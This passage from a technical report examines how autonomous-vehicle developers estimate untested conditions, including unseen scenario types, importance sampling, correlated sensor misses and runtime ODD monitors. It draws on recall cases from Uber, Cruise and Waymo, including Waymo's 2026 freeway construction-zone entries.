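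Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose weighting each kind by the severity of its consequences, but the severity of an unseen kind would have to be guessed. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) avoids the guess by counting only "interesting" items, which here would be dangerous failures. If the detector failed dangerously in four of the 30 singletons, the chance that the next encounter is of a new and dangerous kind is about 4 in 10,000. The paper uses such estimates to choose which of several sources to query next, and a developer could use them to choose the city or route where the next drive is most likely to reveal a new hazard.

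Somebody also has to decide what counts as a kind. If "pedestrian" is one kind, nearly everything has appeared many times, but if every combination of clothing, posture, light and background is a separate kind, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Fine distinctions can matter. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Person, pole and sign are familiar in both scenes, but in the second the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

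Pal and colleagues calculated the share of use that falls in states with fewer than a set number of examples, and showed that it depends strongly on how the states are defined. In wearable motion sensor recordings of two people, dividing 14 activities further by sensor tilt and intensity of movement gave 44 and then 78 states, and the share rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. They found a similar figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. Their calculations use each state's share of the sample as its probability, so states that never appeared get no weight, and the 95% falls entirely in states with one to four examples. For a safety case, the developer should define the states before counting and report how the estimate changes with a finer division.

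The formula also assumes that the encounters are drawn independently from the conditions the cars will meet in service. If a car films the same overturned trailer in 50 frames and the developer counts frames, the trailer no longer counts as a singleton and the estimate is too low. A record made in one city in summer can only be used to estimate how often something new will appear in that city in summer.

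### Collecting every coupon

Another approach is to estimate how long to keep recording before the list of scenario types is complete. Statisticians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who buy packets until they own every picture in a set. Pfeffer and Sax (2020) apply it to a simple overtaking manoeuvre in *Real data-based validation of highly automated driving functions using simulation methods*. They combine eight conditions such as rain, fog and light, at three levels each, with different speeds and distances, giving about 50 million variations.

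If all *N* variations were equally common, a car would have to drive on average about *N*(ln *N* + 0.577) scenarios, or roughly 900 million, to meet every one. Pfeffer and Sax consider a Zipf distribution more realistic, in which the second most common variation is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The expected number rises to about *N*(ln *N*)², or 16 billion. For a 99.9% chance of meeting them all, they estimate 20 billion scenarios, or about 2 billion kilometres. These figures cover one manoeuvre and only the variations that the engineers had already listed.

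In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues extend the method to scenario types that nobody has listed. They add a hypothetical undiscovered type with an assumed probability, reduce the probabilities of the known types so that the total stays at one, and simulate how many scenarios it takes to see every type at least once. In one example, a developer has 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types.

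| Assumed probability of the missing type | Scenarios needed for a 99% chance of seeing every type |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 |

The 50,000 scenarios are enough to rule out a missing type at the first level but not at the second. When the missing type is much rarer than all the known ones, the required number hardly depends on the simulation and is close to ln(100) divided by the assumed probability, which gives 46,052 for the first row. This is the same bound as for failure-free testing, with the appearance of a new type in place of a failure.

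Ruling out any unseen type more common than 1 in 10,000 scenarios does not limit the combined frequency of rarer types. Suppose there are 1,000 rarer types, each making up 1 in 100,000 scenarios. After 50,000 scenarios, about 607 of them would still be missing, and about one new scenario in 165 would be of an unseen type. The Good–Turing estimate would detect this, because about 303 of the types would have appeared exactly once, and 303 divided by 50,000 is also about one in 165. A developer who uses the coupon collector's method should therefore also report how many types appeared only once.

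Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the 45 types and their frequencies are invented, that suitable values for the missing type's probability are hard to choose in advance, and that the method assumes independent scenarios. They also warn that more data from flatlands are unlikely to reveal scenarios specific to mountains.

### Making rare events common

If a dangerous event is known but rare, testers can produce it more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling, the same principle as the weighting of night encounters. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. With *n* tests, the estimated crash rate is

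*μ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ P(crash | *x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

Suppose one in 10,000 encounters with other cars is a very close cut-in, and the tested car crashes in 2% of these and never otherwise. Random sampling would produce an average of one crash per 500,000 encounters. A tester who makes half of 10,000 simulated encounters close cut-ins will see about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of close cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or two per million encounters, the same rate as under random sampling.

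Simulating rare events more often can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging cut-ins as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used a learned model of the surrounding traffic and found 2 to 20 times as many rare events as random sampling. The gain was probably smaller because searching whole traffic situations is harder than searching one manoeuvre.

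*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) notes that with few tests, the estimate may not settle on an accurate value. One reason is that a crash gets a very large weight if it happens in a scenario the testers thought harmless and therefore seldom chose. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) limits this problem by drawing a fixed share *ε* of the tests from normal traffic and the rest from situations where a model predicts failures. No weight can then exceed 1/*ε*, so if a tenth of the tests come from normal traffic, the largest possible weight is 10. If the model is wrong, the search for failures takes longer, but correctly weighted results remain unbiased.

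Yang and colleagues state that their sampling is certain to cover all failure states eventually. This is true only of states that can occur in the model of normal traffic, because a scenario with *p*(*x*) = 0 never appears in either part of the mixture. The frequencies in the model matter as much. If close cut-ins really happen in one of 1,000 encounters instead of one in 10,000, the true crash rate in the example is 20 per million, but the estimate remains two per million. More simulated tests make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The developer therefore has to show that *p*, rather than the set of test scenarios, resembles the road.

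The evidence for *p* usually comes from recordings of human drivers. *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes how a Virginia Tech team built a small weighted test set by drawing about 300,000 random segments, covering some 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles. Such recordings are a good basis for ordinary traffic but a weaker one for rare events. Chen and colleagues warn that traffic models fitted to real data often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates, largely because they represent the rare extremes poorly. Importance sampling relies on the model most heavily in those extremes.

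This kind of testing also does little to examine perception. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines a scenario as the states of the vehicles and the actions of the surrounding traffic, with no camera image or lidar signal. Such tests show how well a car reacts to a cut-in it has perceived correctly. To estimate a miss rate in the same way, a developer would need to know how often different clothing, glare and backgrounds occur on the road, and would need simulated images realistic enough to cause the same misses as real ones would. Guerriero and colleagues' method avoids simulation by selecting from real images, but it can select only what someone has recorded.

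### Looking for weaknesses without counting them

Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong, so it can identify conditions that have never appeared in any recording. For scenarios whose interactions engineers do not fully understand, ISO 21448 recommends exploratory methods such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts begin with an unsafe action, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, and work back through the system to find how it could happen. They might identify low sun on a wet road as a cause even if they have no images of it. The analysis does not show how often such a condition occurs, and it is limited to conditions the analysts can imagine.

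*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings to correct experts' views on what causes a lidar detector to miss objects. At Bosch, the researchers asked experts for causes, and the first list included objects partly hidden by others, objects cut off at the edge of the view, and reflections. The researchers built these causes into a Bayesian network and estimated the probabilities from one part of the data. They then searched the other part for scenes whose results were improbable under the model. Experts examined these scenes for causes the model lacked, such as dense traffic or cars loaded on a trailer. The researchers kept a new cause if adding it reduced the number of improbable scenes.

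This method turns some unknown conditions into known ones with little guesswork, and it lets experts review a small number of scenes instead of the whole dataset. Some of the improbable scenes contained labelling errors. But the method can find only causes that are present in the recordings, and the labels must be good enough to show that the detector missed something.

Defect-based testing goes further by building a test set around expected weaknesses. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) choose a type of defect, add test data that should expose it, and check whether the component's score falls. If it does, the new data are useful, and they repeat the process with another type of defect. One of their measures is whether the data contain every combination of a few attributes at a time, such as the pairs that Langner compares.

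Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a stop-sign recogniser and on software that marks railway tracks in images. Both performed worse on the extended test sets, so the added data exposed weaknesses. When a search like this finds nothing, the component may be good or the search may be poor. A developer could check the search by withholding a known weakness from the testers, such as poor detection of yellow clothing, and seeing whether they find it. Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested, and they would add a runtime monitor to catch some of them.

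### When sensors fail together

A developer can also argue that an unforeseen condition is unlikely to defeat every sensor at once. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. At 95% confidence, supporting the one-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 failure-free encounters for each sensor, while supporting the one-in-a-million rate by testing the pair directly takes about 3 million. ISO 21448 describes this use of redundancy, on the condition that the channels share no failure modes.

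Most of the claim then depends on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If they are tested on the same 3,000 encounters and never both miss the same pedestrian, the result supports a joint miss rate of only one in 1,000. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the assumption, and testing it directly would take the millions of encounters that the method was meant to avoid.

Betschinske and colleagues describe two models that Berk and colleagues used to derive requirements for single sensors. The binomial model treats sensor errors as independent. The beta-binomial model lets the miss rate vary from one encounter to the next for all sensors together, which makes their errors correlated. With an average miss rate *μ* and a correlation *ρ*, the probability that two sensors both miss is

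P(both miss) = *μ*² + *ρμ*(1 − *μ*).

| Correlation | Joint misses per million encounters, if each sensor misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a test of ordinary size, makes joint misses 11 times as frequent.

Fog can make two sensors miss the same pedestrian much more often than the product of their average miss rates. Suppose fog makes up 0.2% of encounters, and each sensor misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and 0.02% otherwise. Each sensor's average miss rate is then about one in 1,000, but both miss the same pedestrian 320 times per million encounters, even if their errors within fog are independent. A developer whose tests contained no fog would measure 0.02% for each sensor, multiply, and claim one joint miss in 25 million encounters. The true rate would be 8,000 times higher. Redundancy makes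 the claim more sensitive to a missing condition because the developer multiplies two rates that are both too low.

Direct measurements of the correlation are harder to find than models of it, but sensors clearly share some causes of error. Two of the three causes on the Bosch experts' list, hidden and cut-off objects, can affect a camera as much as a lidar if the two have a similar view. Other causes affect some sensors much more than others. In fog, for example, radar works better than a camera or lidar. Koopman's slides show a camera-based detector missing a person in front of a dark vehicle. A lidar might not have the same difficulty, because it measures distance.

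The two sensors can also fail together because of how their networks were trained. If the same people labelled the training data for both networks and overlooked the same half-hidden children, both networks may learn to ignore such children. Both may also fail to recognise an object that appears in neither training set, such as a person in a large costume, even when it is clearly visible to both sensors. Developers can measure joint misses in fog or glare by recording more driving in those conditions, but they cannot plan recordings of an object they have not foreseen. The safety case therefore has no good grounds for assuming that two sensors will miss such an object much less often than one.

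## What have cars in service revealed about testing before release?

Most of the failures behind recalls of driverless cars involved things a developer could have listed in advance, such as traffic cones, school buses, flooded roads and gates. The most detailed public accounts are usually the recall reports that American law requires manufacturers to file when they find a safety defect. Independent investigators have also reported on a few crashes. For a driverless fleet, a recall generally means a software update, and the cars often stay in service.

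### Uber in Tempe and Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict in time that she would cross in front of the car. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking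 for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver looking at a phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. The software made errors in both perception and prediction. A test that checked only whether the component reported an object in the right place would have counted Herzberg as detected. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so a test set with a realistic mix of pedestrians would have included many such crossings.

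A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 was much harder to foresee. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report for 950 cars, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had therefore tried to move the car out of traffic. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million to 300 million miles. Unlike the crossing in Tempe, this combination of events was so rare that road testing before release would probably have missed it, as the heavy-tail argument predicts.

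### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Its usual steps before an expansion include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes. In 2026, its cars repeatedly entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction:

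| Dates in 2026 | Known entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Temporary freeway restrictions and operational changes |
| 18 May | 7 | Freeway restrictions, then a recall with a software update |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Software change on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Nationwide freeway pause and another recall |

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs in April and drove past them into construction zones that road authorities had planned in advance. In May, its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The April incidents suggest a perception failure, but "and/or" leaves open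 whether perception or planning caused those in May.

The recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority than other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made changes to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help if a car entered one anyway. It began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet by 29 June. The report does not give the number of closures in Waymo's tests before the freeway service opened or before the update.

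*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) uses the recall documents to describe the autumn entries, which followed the same pattern. Three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo changed its software that day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Neither article reports whether those three already had the new software; the June update had taken about two weeks to reach the whole fleet.

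California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where construction workers were present, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

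On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E-086, which covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, but this one also covers the sixth. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries and was still working on a final remedy at the end of the month. Wilkins quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California department but linking to the recall report. The quoted wording again attributes the fault to both perception and the car's response, without distinguishing how much each contributed.

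Construction closures were clearly foreseeable, and after the spring Waymo knew that its cars handled them badly. The autumn entries are therefore evidence about the June update and the tests Waymo used to approve it. They do not show whether those tests included no closures like the ones in October and November, or too few to expose the remaining failures.

### When the car detects the danger and drives on

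Some failures would have happened even with better perception tests. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The encounter would have counted as a success in a perception test, because the fault was in how the car responded. Waymo must have foreseen floods to some extent, since its software could already detect them, but the recall report does not mention any earlier tests of the car's response.

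Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In effect, Waymo narrowed the ODD instead of correcting the driving behaviour. This reduces exposure to floods only if the forecasts and maps identify the right roads in time, so the safety argument also needs evidence that they do.

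The school bus recall of December 2025 shows that an update can break behaviour that worked before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no trouble at school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software had wrongly calculated that the cars were blocking the bus.

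According to the official account, the fault therefore lay in prediction and the planning rule that depended on it. American drivers must routinely stop for school buses, so the condition was foreseeable. Any test results from before August would have been for different software, and retraining a perception component causes the same problem. Waymo does not say in the report whether it tested the August release on stopped school buses.

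Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, traced the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after the update was complete. The new inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, while Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026. The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. Neither agency has yet determined why the cars continued to pass buses, so it is too early to attribute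 the later incidents to the original prediction error.

Another recall, filed on 19 November 2026, may have involved a problem with memory as much as sight. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision that happened after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction and the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. A human driver would normally remember the signal. The description does not establish whether the software lost track of the officer or gave the signal too little weight. Single images of officers giving signals could not test for this failure, because it depends on what happens after the officer disappears from view.

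### Cases with no stated cause

Earlier recalls involved objects that a camera or lidar might have trouble detecting, such as thin chains, but the public records do not confirm that perception was at fault. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles* describes a recall of 1,212 cars after an investigation that cited 16 reports of collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* gives the cause only as "NR", for "not reported". The cars may have failed to detect the chains, or detected them and misjudged whether they blocked the way.

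The field is equally uninformative in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, which covers the cars' "insufficient ability to avoid" poles standing where vehicles can drive. The report lists both the software and the map as defective components, so detection was probably not the whole problem. Poles, gates and chains are common and easy to stage on a test track, but neither recall proves that Waymo left them out of its tests.

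In January 2026, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that the agency opened an inquiry that month, and the NTSB also opened one. Until they publish findings, the crash cannot show whether the car's perception failed, because a car that detects a child immediately may still be unable to stop in time.

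### A good record on average

Waymo's overall crash record contrasts with these cases. According to Rivers, the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fair comparison must account for where the cars drive, because crashes are more frequent on busy city streets than in quiet suburbs.

Waymo's researchers published their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They start from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They then divide the area into small map cells and weight the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. This is the same calculation as the reweighting of day and night tests, applied to human drivers. An invented example with two areas shows its effect:

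| | Human injury crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suburbs | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| City centre | 6 | 20% | 75% |

Human drivers average 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, but they would average 5.0 if they drove where the robotaxis drive. A fleet with 0.9 injury crashes per million miles is 68% below the ordinary human average and 82% below the average adjusted for location. The researchers also raise the human figures to account for crashes not reported to the police, since a robotaxi company has to report its own crashes much more completely.

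Even with matching by place, robotaxis may drive at different hours or in different weather from other cars in the same map cell. The allowance for unreported crashes is also an estimate. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo's figure is therefore approximate, but these problems would have to be very large to cancel out the whole advantage.

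The overall record also combines many software versions. The August 2025 release introduced a fault at school buses that may not have changed the overall crash rate much, and miles driven before that release provide little evidence about the fault. Similarly, the overall record provides little evidence about a new type of road, which adds few miles to the total at first.

### How can both records be true?

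A repeated failure can have almost no effect on the average crash rate if the conditions that cause it are rare or it seldom leads to a collision. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance that Waymo's cars have driven, and Waymo's cars had 180, or 82% fewer. The 13 times Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May may not have caused any injury crashes. Even if each had added one, the total would have been 193, still 81% fewer than human drivers.

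The California department was concerned about the danger to construction workers, which a fleet average hardly reflects. An entry is a driving failure even without a collision, and whether a worker is standing in the lane at that moment is partly luck. The freeway entries therefore matter even though the overall record is good, but neither they nor the recalls show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous overall than human drivers, given the millions of miles the cars have driven without a crash.

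Comparing cars with human drivers can also be useful for a single condition. Before Waymo decided on the school bus recall, its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall report gives no figures for this comparison. If Waymo's cars did so less often than people, that would help to show how much danger the defect added, but it would not show that the update had removed it.

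### Failures without a count of successes

Recall reports list failures but usually omit how often the cars handled the same condition correctly. The eight freeway entries between 1 October and 6 November would be 1% of encounters if Waymo's cars had encountered 800 closed lanes in those weeks, and 0.01% if they had encountered 80,000. Without the number of encounters, nobody outside the company can compare the failure rate in service with a rate from its tests.

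A failure in service does not prove that the tests were unrepresentative. Suppose the updated cars entered one in every 1,000 closed lanes they encountered. A test of 300 closures with the same mix as the road would have a 74% chance of showing no entries, yet the fleet would average eight entries over 8,000 closures in service. The developer's mistake would have been to infer too much from 300 closures without an entry.

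Counting each car separately can also exaggerate the number of independent failures. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, with seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same badly marked closure, much as one detector misses the same pedestrian in many successive frames. For estimating a failure rate, the spring entries may therefore be closer to three independent observations than 13, although each of the seven cars could still have hit a worker at that closure.

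In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that Waymo has a broader problem with how it tests its corrections, because floods, school buses and construction zones each caused further trouble after a quick fix that Waymo had considered sufficient. The official records support this well for construction zones, where seven entries in May followed the restrictions in April. They also support it for school buses, where incidents followed the 2025 update. The flood report of 6 May lists only one event, on the day Waymo introduced the restrictions, so it does not show whether they failed. Koopman wrote after the June recall, and the autumn entries have since strengthened the case on construction zones.

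Koopman also asks whether switching to end-to-end machine learning has made Waymo's faults harder to fix. The recall reports do not show whether it has. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in a rigorous approach to validating and refining its technology, and some of the reports show that it found faults through its own monitoring before anyone was hurt. But showing that a correction works requires different evidence, and Waymo has published much less of it.

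These cases can refute a specific claim, such as that the June update kept cars out of closed lanes. To find out why the claim failed, an outside assessor would need to know how many closures the tests included, how workers had marked them, and how the cars performed at each, along with the corresponding counts from the road. If the tests included only ramps with closure signs, the cars' entry into coned lanes in the autumn would suggest that the tests had missed that kind of closure. If the tests included hundreds of coned lanes and a few cars had driven through, the problem would be the decision to accept that result.

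## Can monitoring and gradual release make up for untested conditions?

Waymo responded to the flood and the lane closures partly by keeping its cars off the roads where they had failed. A developer can also plan such limits before release. The developer can then argue that the car stays within tested conditions, that it detects when it leaves them, or that the fleet grows slowly enough for early surprises to do little harm. These claims are weaker than the claim that the tests represent the whole road, but each needs its own evidence.

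### Limiting the car to tested conditions

Experts usually write the ODD first and plan the tests around it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order and derive the ODD from recordings. Each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as light or rainfall. A new condition *x* has an affinity to each recorded point *i* that shrinks with the scaled distance *d*ᵢ between them, and the method combines the affinities:

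*α*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ²/2), *α*(*x*) = 1 − Π(1 − *α*ᵢ).

A condition at a distance of 1 from one recorded point and 2 from another has affinities of 0.61 and 0.14, which combine to 0.66. The condition belongs to the ODD if its combined affinity exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of familiar conditions falls outside the ODD.

The method, which the researchers tried on an aviation problem, merges repeated recordings of the same condition. A thousand recordings of dry afternoons count no more than one, and a single foggy drive can be enough to include fog in the ODD. Because that drive doesn't show that the detector works in fog, a developer would also have to set a minimum number of tests for each region of the ODD.

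Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use a detector's results to set the boundary of the ODD. They ran a camera detector on BDD100k, a collection of driving images labelled by weather, scene and time of day, and used an algorithm to sort the conditions into ten groups. Two groups, one of clear nights and one of overcast days on city streets, were associated with unreliable detection, so they excluded both. The remaining ODD still contained 87% of the validation images.

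The detector still worked poorly in some conditions inside the narrowed ODD. The published results imply that it missed at least one object in 40 to 47% of the images there. Using the ISCaP template, the researchers calculate an upper limit of about one crash every three minutes. This limit is extremely pessimistic because they count every missed car ahead as a crash, but it shows that a detector can still be far from safe after the worst conditions are removed.

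Within the narrowed ODD, the developer still needs the right share of each condition.

### How does the car know where it is?

A limit helps only if the car recognises when it has reached it. A runtime monitor is software that detects this by watching the vehicle in service and signalling when inputs or conditions fall outside what the developer tested. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument in which a driverless truck must measure each condition correctly, recognise that the combination lies outside the ODD, and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place. If the truck fails to recognise that it has left the ODD, nobody can guarantee that it could still perform that manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) concludes that a safe stop after a further fault could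 depend on luck.

The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines moderate rain for a valet parking system as 0.25 to 0.77 centimetres an hour and classifies fog by visibility in metres. A rain sensor, a clock and a satellite receiver can check many such limits without a neural network. Limits learned from data need more care. One rule that the paper's software derived from simulations places heavier rain inside the operational design domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside it when visibility is better, which is the reverse of what an engineer would expect.

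No simple sensor can detect roadworks or an unusual costume. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using vision-language models, which relate images to text, to describe driving scenes in ODD terms, but a monitor that relies on such a model is itself a learned perception component.

Another kind of monitor scores how unfamiliar the sensor data are, without identifying the cause. Engineers store the features the network produced for its training data. In service, the monitor measures how far the features of each new frame are from the nearest stored ones, and raises an alarm if the distance is large. However, the network can handle an unfamiliar scene well and fail in a familiar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that very good scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression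 of safety. They recommend judging monitors by whether they reject the network's wrong outputs.

### A separate estimate for scope

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, has developed a monitor called an "uncertainty wrapper", which Kläs and Sembach introduced. It is software that surrounds a network, treats it as a black box, and uses two separate models. A quality model groups inputs by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and gives each group an upper bound on the error rate. A scope model estimates the probability that the network is operating outside the conditions for which its developers trained and validated it.

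Jöckel, a researcher at the institute, illustrates this with a traffic sign recogniser meant for Germany. The wrapper's upper bound on the error probability is 0.2% on a dry German road and 1.7% in rain. The bound is 100% at coordinates in New York, because none of the evidence applies there.

A cautious estimate of the error probability assumes that every out-of-scope output is wrong. This gives *s* + (1 − *s*)*u*, where *s* is the probability of being out of scope and *u* is the error bound within scope. If *s* is 5% and *u* is 0.2%, the estimate is about 5.2%, almost all of it from the scope model.

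The scope model is also harder to test. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the institute's researchers applied a wrapper to series of ten images of German traffic signs. For 65.9% of the cases, the wrapper put the error probability at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. This bound holds only if the calibration data represent the intended use. To approximate that use, the researchers added rain, darkness and other defects to the images, based on weather records and street locations. All the images were within scope, and the experiment left out the scope model. It therefore supports the wrapper's estimates for known conditions, but doesn't show that the wrapper can recognise untested ones.

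### What does a false-alarm rate mean per hour?

Studies usually report false alarms as a percentage of images or frames, which can make a monitor look more practical than it is. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (*TRIM*, 2026) monitored a lidar detector on nuScenes recordings. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, as it did in 15% of test frames. Their monitor uses a summary of the detector's internal activity over four successive frames to predict whether the latest frame is an error.

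The frames are half a second apart, so an hour of driving has 7,200 of them, about 6,100 without an error and 1,100 with one. The hourly figures follow from the published rates:

| Share of error frames caught | False alarms among error-free frames | False-alarm frames per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 1,460 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 3,060 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 3,920 | 20% |
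| 95% | 75.9% | 4,630 | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time. Because alarms in neighbouring frames would merge, the car would stop fewer than 4,630 times an hour, but it would spend three quarters of its error-free driving under a false alarm. Limiting needless stops to one in 100 hours would require the monitor to raise a false alarm in only about one in 600,000 error-free frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend their monitor as a supporting signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

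*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts separate alarms instead of frames. Its monitor predicts whether the car's planned path will come too close to another road user. At 30 false alarms an hour, the monitor caught 34 to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planning software, and at 120 it caught 71 to 84%. The test recordings cover only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure performance at one false alarm an hour. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours would take 300 hours without one.

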